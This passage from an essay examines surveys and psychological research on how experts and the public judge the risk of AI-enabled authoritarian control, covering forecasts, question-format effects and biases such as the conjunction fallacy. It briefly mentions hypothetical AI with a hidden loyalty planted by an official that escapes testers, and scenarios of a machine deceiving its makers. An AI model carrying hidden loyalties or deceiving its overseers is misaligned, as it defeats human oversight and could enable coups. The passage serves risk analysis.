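| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 |
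| makes political decisions | −17.0 | +4.0 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −28.7 | −6.2 |

Experts and the public both expected surveillance, in private and in public, and the experts were if anything more certain. This suggests that people don't find all AI-enabled control far-fetched.

On AI political decisions, the experts were close to evenly balanced and the public leaned against, a gap of 21 points. That gap could easily be due to which experts happened to rate the statement. The 119 experts rated 15 statements each, so only about 25 rated any one statement, and chance alone could move an expert average by some 26 points. The 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is almost certainly too large to be explained this way.

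Where the two groups differed most, the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would become an independent threat that escapes control or destroys humanity, while the experts thought it more likely that existing institutions would use AI as a tool. The experts were much more confident that AI would favor certain groups of people (+66.7 against the public's +13.0), decide who gets an important loan (+68.1 against +35.7), and decide on hiring and dismissal (+55.2 against +24.5).

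In AI-enabled authoritarian control, AI is an instrument that people use. If the experts are right, the public may be underrating this kind of danger while overrating the danger of AI rebelling. But the experts rated nearly every outcome, good or bad, as more likely than the public did, with an overall average of +25.2 compared with the public's +12.7. Their higher ratings for this kind of danger may partly reflect a general belief that AI will soon do a great deal, rather than insight into institutions.

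Experts also viewed public surveillance more negatively than the public did. Asked to assume it had happened, they rated AI supervision of behaviour in public at −51.0, while the public rated it at −21.9 and even saw a slight benefit in it. This reverses the general trend, in which experts were more positive about AI than the public. The public may expect cameras and have partly accepted them, but the comparison is weak evidence because it includes only about 25 experts.

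The researchers found their experts through their own academic contacts and the published email addresses of AI authors and conference speakers. They wrote to about 450 people, and 77 of the 119 in the sample lived in Germany. Eleven claimed only basic knowledge of AI. More importantly, AI experts can judge whether software could follow everyone in a city, but they have no special knowledge of whether a government would dare to use it or whether judges would stop it. Brauner and colleagues warn against taking the absolute ratings too seriously, because experts tend to be only slightly better than other people at predicting such developments.

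### Forecasts for the largest democracies

No one can compare a rating between "will not happen" and "will happen" with a forecast such as Ruth's 5%. Experts, at least, have given actual probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

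Forecasters estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, as measured by the Democracy Index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The index currently rates two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When the question made no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about two in 2040.

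The institute also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten would be authoritarian by 2040 in this scenario, and a 5% chance that five or more would be. To reach four, two of today's eight largest democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would have to become authoritarian.

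The 25% covers any two of the eight, so the chance for a particular country is likely to be lower. Suppose that each had the same probability *p* of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others. The probability that at least two do so is then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − 8*p*(1 − *p*)⁷

which comes to 25% when *p* is about 12%. The same *p* gives a chance of about 6% that three or more fall, close to the experts' 5%. Real countries face different risks, and a collapse in one could encourage another, so 12% is only an illustration. It does give a sense of the scale. In a world of rapid AI progress, these experts seem to regard the loss of a major democracy within 14 years as unlikely in any given country but far from fanciful.

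They also thought it more likely than mass death. In the same rapid-progress world, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. That is a lower probability over a much longer period. These forecasters disagree with people who dismiss authoritarian outcomes as more far-fetched than extinction.

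The 25% should not be read as the probability of AI-enabled authoritarian control, because a country counts as authoritarian whatever made it so. A democracy that fell to a strongman after mass unemployment would count, even if he never used AI to control anybody. Forecasters who gave high numbers argued that rapid AI progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, which is the mechanism at issue here. But they also argued that it widens the range of political outcomes, especially towards less democratic ones.

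The forecast can also leave out repression, because a government can weaken courts, harass journalists and watch its opponents for years before an index classifies the country as authoritarian. It doesn't measure the risk of stable totalitarianism either, because it counts authoritarian countries without estimating how long they would stay that way.

The institute asked forecasters about catastrophes caused by AI and catastrophes from any cause, so it could calculate how much of the risk they attributed to AI. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. The published account gives no equivalent figure for authoritarianism. The only indication of AI's role there is that little changes in the general forecast, while the chance of a bad outcome is substantial in the rapid-progress forecast.

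### Is the public more sceptical than experts?

The public took part in the same round of LEAP, but the institute's account doesn't include the public's forecast on authoritarianism. It does include one for another danger, an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, compared with 62% from the median expert and 70% from the median superforecaster.

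Members of the public gave a serious accident or attack only about half the probability that forecasters with a record of accuracy did, so they don't exaggerate every AI danger. Most of the panel's public group had taken an active part in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the American population, but they are probably more used to giving probabilities than most Americans.

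This result is compatible with the German study, where the public was more inclined than the experts to believe that AI would destroy humanity. An event that kills 50 people is the kind of ordinary harm that experts in both studies considered likely, and the German study's experts were also more confident than the public that criminals would misuse AI. Compared with the experts, the public gave relatively more weight to the destruction of humanity and less to harms well short of it.

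There is little evidence that the public would also give authoritarian control a lower probability than experts do. Forecasters in LEAP most often expected the harmful event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A government using AI against its own people is a different danger, and people may feel they know more about governments than about power grids. Many Americans already distrust their government and the heads of AI companies, which might push their estimates above those of experts.

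AI researchers were worried about authoritarian control before most of these surveys. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 73% of AI researchers thought authoritarian use of AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Like the public polls on worry, this figure doesn't measure how likely respondents think the outcome is.

### A split over who will control the best AI

Some expert disagreement is about the conditions for authoritarian control rather than the outcome. One condition in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI far better than anyone else's. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts about a similar condition at a global scale. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to develop the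 most advanced models in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to.

Only 10% of experts chose a number from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale, so an average would have been close to an answer that few of them gave. CFR suggests that the two camps hold incompatible views of how AI will develop. One camp expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that models will keep improving predictably as developers make them larger.

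Each camp's prediction leaves reason to worry about some form of authoritarian control. If only two or three actors can build the best models, a small group inside one of them would have the kind of advantage that Forethought fears. If dozens of states can build them, rivals could restrain one another, but more autocracies would also have advanced AI to use at home. An expert who moved from the first camp to the second might therefore worry less about a coup in Washington and more about people who already live under a dictator.

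The CFR question was about competition between actors, so the answers don't show how power would be distributed within a country. France and Brazil could each have their own frontier model in 2035 while ten officials in each country decided who was allowed to use it. The 46% is the share of experts who held a view about technology, and no one can convert it into the probability of a political outcome.

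### How the format of a question changes the answer

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how researchers ask for them. In one reported case, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format of the question changed. No new information could reasonably lead a careful person to change their estimate by a factor of 750,000 while filling in a form.

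A likely explanation is that most people have no number in mind until someone asks for one. They feel that extinction is very unlikely and look for an answer that seems to express this. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 5% looks small, and many people would hesitate to type 0.0001%. If the format invites answers such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, a person with the same feeling can easily choose a far smaller number.

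Most people have given just as little thought to the probability of an AI-enabled coup. If Ruth, a schoolteacher, answered 5% on a percentage scale, she might answer 1 in 10,000 on another form the same afternoon. A pollster could report either that she sees a one in twenty chance of dictatorship or that she considers the idea absurd. Answers about surveillance probably depend less on the form, because people have seen the cameras and the chance is not tiny.

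Specialists can run into trouble with formats as well, as happened with an earlier LEAP figure for the chance of rapid AI progress. This number matters a great deal for the forecast about democracies. The 25% applies only if progress is rapid, so anyone who wants an overall probability must also know how likely rapid progress is and what the experts expect without it. In symbols, the calculation is

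P(four or more) = P(rapid) × 25% + P(not rapid) × P(four or more, if not rapid)

LEAP's experts had given a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario, which was an obvious candidate for P(rapid). Using it would make the first part of the sum about 6%.

The 23% figure is the share of the panel that forecasters expected to later choose rapid progress as the scenario that best matched reality, not the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented it as an ordinary probability and corrected this after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, but also sure that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23% even though her probability of rapid progress is close to zero.

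Nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, so asking what a panel will later conclude gives forecasters something definite to predict. But the resulting probability can mislead when someone takes it out of context and multiplies it by another. People estimating the risk of authoritarian control will be strongly tempted to do this, because the probability of a whole scenario usually has to be built from several such estimates. 80,000 Hours' estimate of 0.3% for stable totalitarianism is also the product of three separate guesses, and a reader asked for the final figure directly might well have given a different one.

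Format can't explain all disagreement among experts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. They were considering the same danger in the same tournament, yet some estimates were several hundred thousand times higher than others.

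A median doesn't show that kind of spread. The LEAP median of 25% could come from a panel that mostly answered between 20% and 30%, or from one split between people who thought the collapse of two democracies nearly impossible and people who thought it more likely than not. A member of the public who answered 1% would disagree with most of the first panel but agree with many experts on the second.

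### The probability that is still missing

None of the surveys discussed here reports the probability the public assigns to AI-enabled authoritarian control. The German ratings aren't probabilities, and the published account of LEAP leaves out the public's forecast on authoritarianism. The Clearer Thinking study measured only concern.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists and 2,750 members of the American public on the present state and future of American democracy. The political scientists, who know more about institutions than AI researchers do, saw a partial recovery from the low points of Donald Trump's second term, though serious concerns remained. But the survey doesn't frame the danger in terms of AI, so it can't show whether either group thinks AI makes a collapse more likely.

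These surveys also haven't compared the four forms with one another. The closest comparison is between AI that supervises private life and AI that makes political decisions, but the second isn't one of the four.

The time period matters too. The German statements had a ten-year horizon and the LEAP forecast runs to 2040, but a regime that nobody can remove might arise much later. Ruth estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in her own country within 20 years, and no pollster in these studies asked that question. Her 5% might be typical of the public, or it might be ten times higher or lower than the typical answer.

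## Why is it hard to imagine?

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody has ever staged an AI-enabled coup, so when Ruth tells a pollster that the chance of one is 5%, she must have reached that number some other way. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such estimates, mostly by asking about elections, illnesses, floods and diplomatic crises. Very little of this work concerns AI, so applying it to AI-enabled authoritarian control means assuming that people judge this danger much as they judge other unfamiliar events.

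### Judging by what comes to mind

People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but for each letter most participants chose first place, and the median estimate was that the letter appeared there twice as often. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place.

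The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. In a study of causes of death, students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. Mistakes on that scale were unusual, and participants could generally tell which of two causes was more common if one killed at least twice as many people.

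When an event seems unique, people may have no examples to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they then try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable one, they conclude that the event is impossible or very unlikely. If they think of several, or of a single compelling one, the event seems probable. This describes Ruth's position well, but it was a proposal rather than a finding. The ten experiments in the paper used questions with a correct answer, such as the one about letters.

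The paper also describes how experience limits what people prepare for. An earlier study found that people who managed property on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the damage they needed to worry about. Stable totalitarianism is like a flood higher than any on record. Someone who knows how long the Nazi and Soviet regimes lasted may assume that no tyranny can last longer.

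The scenario is also hard to imagine because it involves an opponent. Chess players find it hard to see the board from the other side, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people generally credit an opponent with less initiative and imagination than themselves. To imagine how an official might use AI to take power, Ruth has to plan it as he would. She has never wanted to overthrow a government, so her plan will probably be cruder than his.

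### Running the story forward

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people judge how probable an outcome is by running the situation forward in their minds, rather like a computer model. The more easily the simulation arrives at the outcome, the more probable it seems. One of their examples was judging how likely the United States was to send troops to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields in the next decade.

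Their experiments, however, were about undoing the past. Students read about a Mr Jones, who was killed when a truck hit his car at a junction, and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have done. When the story said he had taken an unusual route home, 33 of the students' first answers changed the route and only 2 changed the time he left work. When it said he had taken his normal route but left early, 16 changed the time and 8 the route. Nobody in either group wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, although that was just as true.

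The students preferred to remove something unusual from the story and seldom added anything unusual. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to cross-country skiing, where going downhill is easy and climbing is hard. In their view, a believable story about the future mostly moves toward what is normal and adds few unusual events.

To imagine an AI-enabled coup, someone in a stable democracy has to picture machines replacing soldiers, those machines having a hidden loyalty, and every inspector missing it. Each step departs from how they expect things to go. An autocrat who already has cameras and buys better ones is easier to imagine, because little has to change. This could help explain why German survey respondents expected AI to supervise private life but doubted that it would make political decisions. However, they had also seen far more of the first than of the second, which may account for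 some of the difference.

People also tend to imagine changes in whatever they are concentrating on. When the Mr Jones story included more about the teenager who drove the truck, 68% of students who took the part of the teenager's relatives imagined him absent from the scene, compared with 28% of those who took the part of Mr Jones's relatives. The German survey made AI the subject of every statement, so respondents may have imagined the machines changing but not the politicians. A question about an ambitious president might have led them to imagine the reverse.

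It is harder to say which of the four forms this way of thinking makes less believable. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to favour stories with dramatic turning points and to underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that result from slow, gradual change, but they offered this as a hypothesis and said that research was lacking. If they were right, people will tend to underestimate democratic backsliding, which happens through ordinary steps, with no single day that stands out as the day democracy ended. A coup is more dramatic, but it could also seem far-fetched because imagining one requires several strange assumptions.

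### Experiments on imagining an outcome

If people judge an event by how easily they can picture it, picturing it should make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested this before the 1976 US presidential election by asking 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning.

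In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But the two groups made similar predictions of the team's win-loss record. Someone who vividly imagines a coup might likewise become more likely to predict one without changing her view of the steps that would lead to it.

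Carroll also asked some of the students to explain how the outcome had come about. Earlier studies had suggested that explaining a possible event makes it seem more likely because people work out what could cause it. The students who explained the outcome gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it, so imagining it was apparently enough to make it seem more likely. If this holds for politics more generally, reading a coup scenario could make a coup seem more likely to someone who still doesn't understand why soldiers' loyalty matters.

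Other experiments extended the result to people's own lives. Participants who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of work from 1985) describes both results, then examines what happens when an event is hard to picture.

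In a study by Sherman and colleagues, people who imagined having an illness with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than people who only read about the symptoms. When the symptoms were hard to picture, trying to imagine them made the illness seem less likely. Participants apparently treated the difficulty as evidence that they would not fall ill. This finding matters more for AI-enabled coups than any of the earlier results.

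Difficulty in recalling examples has a similar effect on judgment. In one experiment, people rated themselves as more assertive after recalling 12 occasions when they had been *unassertive* than after recalling 12 when they had been assertive. Twelve examples are hard to find, and that difficulty seems to have persuaded people that the trait didn't describe them. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave them a reason to discount the difficulty.

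Suppose a teacher asks Ruth to think of ten ways in which AI could help someone take over her country. She finds two, then gets stuck. She could easily conclude that the danger is small because she can hardly think of how it would happen. If the teacher had asked for only two, she might have been more worried. But she got stuck because she knows little about armies or software, so her difficulty is poor evidence about what a general with a team of engineers could do.

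More recent experiments studied a danger that participants were living through, the pandemic. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research published in 2021, in which people judged the risks better when they read the facts and also imagined the consequences. In a related study, imagining a personal scenario increased the perceived risk of spreading the virus only in older adults, so the effect of imagination varies from person to person. Researchers could also compare people's judgements about infection with actual case numbers, but there are no such numbers for a coup that has never happened.

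### One outcome or four routes

Someone can fail to think of a route simply because the question doesn't mention it. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and fellow psychologist Koehler, explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" mean the same thing, but people usually give the second a higher probability because naming heart disease reminds them of a cause they had not fully counted.

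The theory can be written as a formula. Let *s*(H) be the support for a hypothesis, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and *s*(A) the support for the alternative. The judged probability is then

*s*(H) / [*s*(H) + *s*(A)]

Suppose a pollster asks Ruth how likely it is that AI-enabled authoritarian control will take hold or become much worse in at least one country in the next 20 years. The description brings to mind 20 units of support for yes and 80 for no (the units are invented), so she answers 20%.

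Now the pollster names the four forms and asks for the probability of at least one of them. She thinks of 14 units for a stronger autocracy, 12 for a gradually eroded democracy, 4 for seizure of power by a small group, and 2 for rule that becomes very hard to end. The total of 32 for yes raises her answer to 32/112, or about 29%, although nothing in the world has changed. Most of the increase comes from the two forms she finds easiest to believe, which she had overlooked because the phrase "authoritarian control" made her think of a coup.

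A pollster could also lower Ruth's answer by listing ways the plan could fail. If he mentions courts that block it, an army that refuses and voters who remove the government, the support for "no" might rise from 80 to 120. She would then answer 14% without the list of forms, and 21% with both lists, which is close to her original answer. *Support Theory* reports experimental evidence for both effects, so a fair question about this risk would have to list both the ways it could happen and the ways it could fail to happen.

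Ruth might simply assume that a pollster who mentions something must think it likely. Tversky and Koehler tested a version of this objection by asking each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's telephone number. Nobody could take the digit as a hint from the researchers, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

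Adding up separate estimates for the four forms would be a mistake, though, because the forms can overlap, unlike the categories in the theory's standard examples. A small group that seizes power could also make its rule permanent, and the sum would count that future twice. The pollster avoids this by asking about "at least one" of the forms.

Later research found exceptions. In seven main and six supplementary experiments reported in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that telling people more about the causes of an outcome can make it seem less likely. Perhaps each cause looks improbable on its own, and this impression carries over to the whole. A list of the four forms might have that effect on someone who finds the coup ridiculous and then doubts the other three.

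People give inconsistent probabilities even for yes-or-no questions. Support theory implies that the probabilities they give to an event and to its opposite add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that. When people know little about either possibility, they might reasonably feel they have weak grounds for both. A respondent who gives a coup a 5% chance may therefore be less than 95% sure that it won't happen.

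### Why a detailed story convinces

Adding a route to a list gives the outcome another way to happen, since any one route is enough. But all the events in a story have to happen, so adding an event can't make the story more probable. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Judging the longer version more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

Experts make this error too. In April 1982 Kahneman and Tversky asked 245 Canadian students about possible events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some participants judged an outcome alone, while others judged it together with a possible cause. The table shows the average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the influence of very high answers).

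| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

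The forecasters judged an invasion together with a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break alone, even though the two countries could have broken off relations for other reasons. No individual forecaster was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. People usually encounter predictions about AI the same way, one story at a time, without a shorter version to compare it with.

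Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, participants read about a businessman under police investigation. They ranked him as more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee at all. Forethought's fictional chief executive sends drones against the government after it tries to break up his company. That motive makes his coup easier to believe, but he can't be more likely to stage a coup for that reason than to stage one for any reason.

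Counting helps people avoid the mistake. When participants estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When participants estimated how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. The share fell to 11% among people who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

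A chain of five events shows how large the error can become. Suppose that AI outperforms the best human experts in the skills a coup requires, that an army then gives AI control of its weapons, that someone plants a hidden loyalty in it, that no tester discovers this, and that the attempt succeeds. Give each event a 70% chance, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 70% after one event, 49% after two, 34% after three, 24% after four, and

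0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%, after five. Every step is more likely than not, but the story will probably not come true. Kahneman and Tversky had the informal impression that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. Someone who judges this story by its weakest link will find it as believable as a 70% chance.

The 17% is the probability of only this particular story, and there are other ways to stage a coup. Suppose there were 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance. Someone who considered them one at a time would correctly dismiss each as unlikely, but the chance that one of them happens would be 20%. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underestimate the probability of outcomes like this, which many unlikely routes could produce.

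Multiplying probabilities can mislead sceptics too. The fourth figure in the chain has to be the chance that testers miss a hidden loyalty, given that someone skilled enough to plant one has already done so. A sceptic who instead uses the chance that testers would miss an amateur's attempt will get a product that is too low. Sceptics can also make almost anything look improbable by adding more steps and forgetting that some make the next ones easier.

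People may doubt that something could happen because they can't imagine how, or believe it because of one vivid story. Ruth might put the chance of a coup at 5% because she can't think of a way it would work, while a friend who has just read about Dr Nathan Reeves, the official who builds a hidden loyalty into an army's machines, puts it at 40%. The friend has learned one way a coup could happen, which is useful. But if that is the only reason their estimates differ, he is treating that route as likely because the story was told well, and she is assuming that nobody could find a way because she can't think of one.

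### "It sounds like a film"

Ruth's first reaction to the coup was that it sounded like a film. Films give people ready-made images of an event, which should make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought that many of their readers would have noticed this effect after watching a film about an accidental nuclear war. But films also teach people to think of such events as fiction, so someone who hears about a robot army and is reminded of a film may feel she already knows that the claim is fanciful.

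The German survey gives some reason to doubt that people disbelieve a risk just because it resembles fiction. Constant surveillance has been a theme of dystopian novels at least since George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, yet respondents rated it among the most likely developments they were shown. They also rated the destruction of humanity by AI, the plot of many films, as more likely than AI experts did. Films may have made that outcome easier to imagine, but this is a guess, because the survey had no questions about films.

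Films may matter more for what they leave out than for what they show. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a person who has produced one compelling story finds it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently. Someone who associates dangerous AI with a machine that turns on its makers may therefore reject that scenario as a film plot and never consider a machine that obeys a minister perfectly.

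Resemblance to a film is weak evidence for or against a scenario, because screenwriters choose events that are exciting, and exciting events can be likely or unlikely. The resemblance does give readers some reason to suspect that a writer added details such as drones for effect. The better response is to ask whether the scenario is still plausible without them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds ridiculous. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the idea with the example of a man who hears about evolution and replies that monkeys obviously can't turn into humans, so he needn't think about it further. He has noticed that the claim clashes with his everyday experience, but hasn't asked whether that experience is any guide to what happens over millions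 of years.

Yudkowsky accepts that dismissing claims that sound absurd is often useful, because most of them are false. He describes three situations in which this habit goes wrong. A person may know an underlying law that should override her first impression, such as the physics that explains why a helium balloon rises although most objects fall. She may ignore abstract evidence, such as a body of studies, because its conclusion sounds silly. Or the familiar pattern may end within the period she is trying to predict. In 1913, for example, an American prosecutor cited the inventor Lee de Forest's promise to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years as evidence of fraud.

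Ruth relies on a familiar pattern, that one man can't seize a modern democracy without thousands of willing helpers. If AI could do most of their work, the reason for that pattern would be gone. Her doubt is well founded as long as armies consist mainly of people. But people tend to misjudge rapid growth, so they may also misjudge how soon this could change.

Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to rely on their sense of the absurd. Some of his readers objected that his evidence was selective, because people remember the ridiculous-sounding predictions that came true and forget most of the far larger number that were wrong. One reader recalled a list of predictions made in 1900 about the twentieth century and thought perhaps half had been roughly right, so people at the time had some ability to predict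 the future.

The objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out a more modest point that one of the same readers made. Calling something absurd is a strong bet against it. Suppose Ruth dismisses ten predictions as absurd, giving each a 1% chance, and one comes true. She was right nine times out of ten, yet 10% would have been a much better estimate. Her sense of the absurd was useful, but she trusted it too much.

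### Plausibility ratings for AI scenarios

Few researchers have asked people directly whether stories about dangerous AI are plausible. In one study, 325 people rated both the plausibility and the probability of scenarios in which a machine becomes intelligent enough to deceive its makers, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work. These two ratings come unusually close to separating plausibility from perceived likelihood. The study examined whether the answers varied with the "Dark Triad" of personality traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy.

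They did, among participants who said they knew something about machine learning. In the whole sample, Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted how people saw the risks of narrower, more ordinary AI, even after the researchers controlled for broader personality traits. People who often think about manipulation may find it easier to imagine a manipulator, which would fit the idea that most people underrate an opponent's cunning. But the study measured everything at one time, so it can't show that personality caused the difference.

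In those scenarios the deception comes from the AI itself, so a participant could find them ridiculous and still believe that her own government would use AI to track its critics.

The Clearer Thinking study described authoritarian control, and its longer descriptions made little difference to people's average concern. That could mean vivid detail affects judgments about AI less than it affected judgments about elections and illnesses. But participants only read the examples and weren't asked to imagine them or rate their likelihood. The stadium arrest in the longer text was also a real event in an existing autocracy, and people have the least trouble picturing authoritarian control in that form.

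## Why do people expect their own country to be spared?

A person can picture an AI-enabled coup clearly and still assume it would happen somewhere else. Ruth, the schoolteacher who put the chance of one in her own country at 5%, might give a higher figure for a neighbouring country with much the same constitution. Psychologists have several explanations for this confidence, and political scientists have tested a different idea, that people overlook threats to democracy when their own side is responsible. But not everyone is this confident. In 2026, most Americans told pollsters that their democracy was in danger.

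### Bad luck and other people

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events*, asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. In a second study, students read lists other students had made of the factors affecting their own chances. This reduced the readers' optimism but didn't eliminate it. They had apparently been considering their own advantages and overlooking other people's.

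Ruth could make the same mistake about her country. She might expect it to be spared because it has independent courts, a free press and an army that stays out of politics, forgetting that the neighbouring country has all three.

But Weinstein's students were comparing people, and his result doesn't transfer easily to countries. Most people can be right to think they are safer than average if a few people face most of the risk. Suppose there are 20 democracies, two with a 50% chance of collapse and 18 with a 2% chance. The average is 6.8%, so citizens of the 18 would be right to call their country safer than average. To show bias, a researcher would have to find people in equally risky countries who each thought their own was the safer one. The AI surveys described so far didn't include that comparison. Americans in the Clearer Thinking study did worry more for society than for themselves,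 but that suggests optimism about their own lives rather than about the United States.

Weinstein's students were also more optimistic about misfortunes they thought they could control. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, showed that just choosing a lottery ticket can give people a feeling of control. Office workers bought one-dollar tickets, which some chose themselves and others were given at random. When Langer later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

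Voting might give people a similar feeling. Ruth has helped to remove governments before, so she may assume she could help to remove any government. Elections do remove governments, so her confidence isn't an illusion as the office workers' was. It would become one only if AI let a ruler ignore the result and she didn't notice the change. Some evidence also goes against the idea that people overestimate their control over AI, since the German public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of it within ten years.

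### Faith in the system, and in other people's calm

System justification is the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate, even when they work against one's own interests. Jost and Banaji proposed the idea in 1994 to explain why members of disadvantaged groups sometimes accept unflattering stereotypes about themselves. Their paper was a theoretical argument based on earlier research, not an experiment about politics.

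The theory suggests that people play down the danger of authoritarian control because it is unpleasant to think that the government they depend on could turn against them. But Americans in 2026 don't seem very committed to defending their system. PRRI's *Seven in Ten Americans Believe Democratic Freedoms Are in Danger* found that only 18% were very proud of the way democracy was working, and seven in ten believed democratic freedoms were in danger. A weaker version of the theory might still be true, because people may complain bitterly about a government and still assume that the constitution will outlast it.

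People also judge danger by watching one another. In 1968 the psychologists Latané and Darley left students in a waiting room while smoke came through a vent. 75% of the students who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two of the researchers' assistants sat with them and ignored the smoke. Those who did not report it had generally decided that it was something harmless, such as steam.

A passenger on the Moscow Metro who sees hundreds of people calmly paying by face could likewise conclude that the cameras are nothing to worry about. But she can't learn from their calm how the police use the images, and some of them may be keeping quiet for the same reason she is. This explanation probably works best for surveillance that arrives gradually and causes no visible alarm. It works less well for arguments about the future of American democracy, because many people are openly alarmed.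 An estimated 7 million Americans joined the "No Kings" protests of October 2025, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). An American who takes comfort from other people's calm must be choosing which people to watch, and may well choose members of her own party.

### Do voters punish undemocratic acts?

Ruth's confidence would be well founded if citizens reliably voted out politicians who attacked democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested this with 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each voter chose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies, age, profession and other details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also backed an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party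 or having the governor ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

An undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. In contests with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points, enough to decide a close race but not a safe seat. About 13% of respondents were willing to punish a candidate when that meant voting against their own party. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

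Graham and Svolik explain this with a simple model. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

*u* = −*a*(*x* − *y*)² − *dM*

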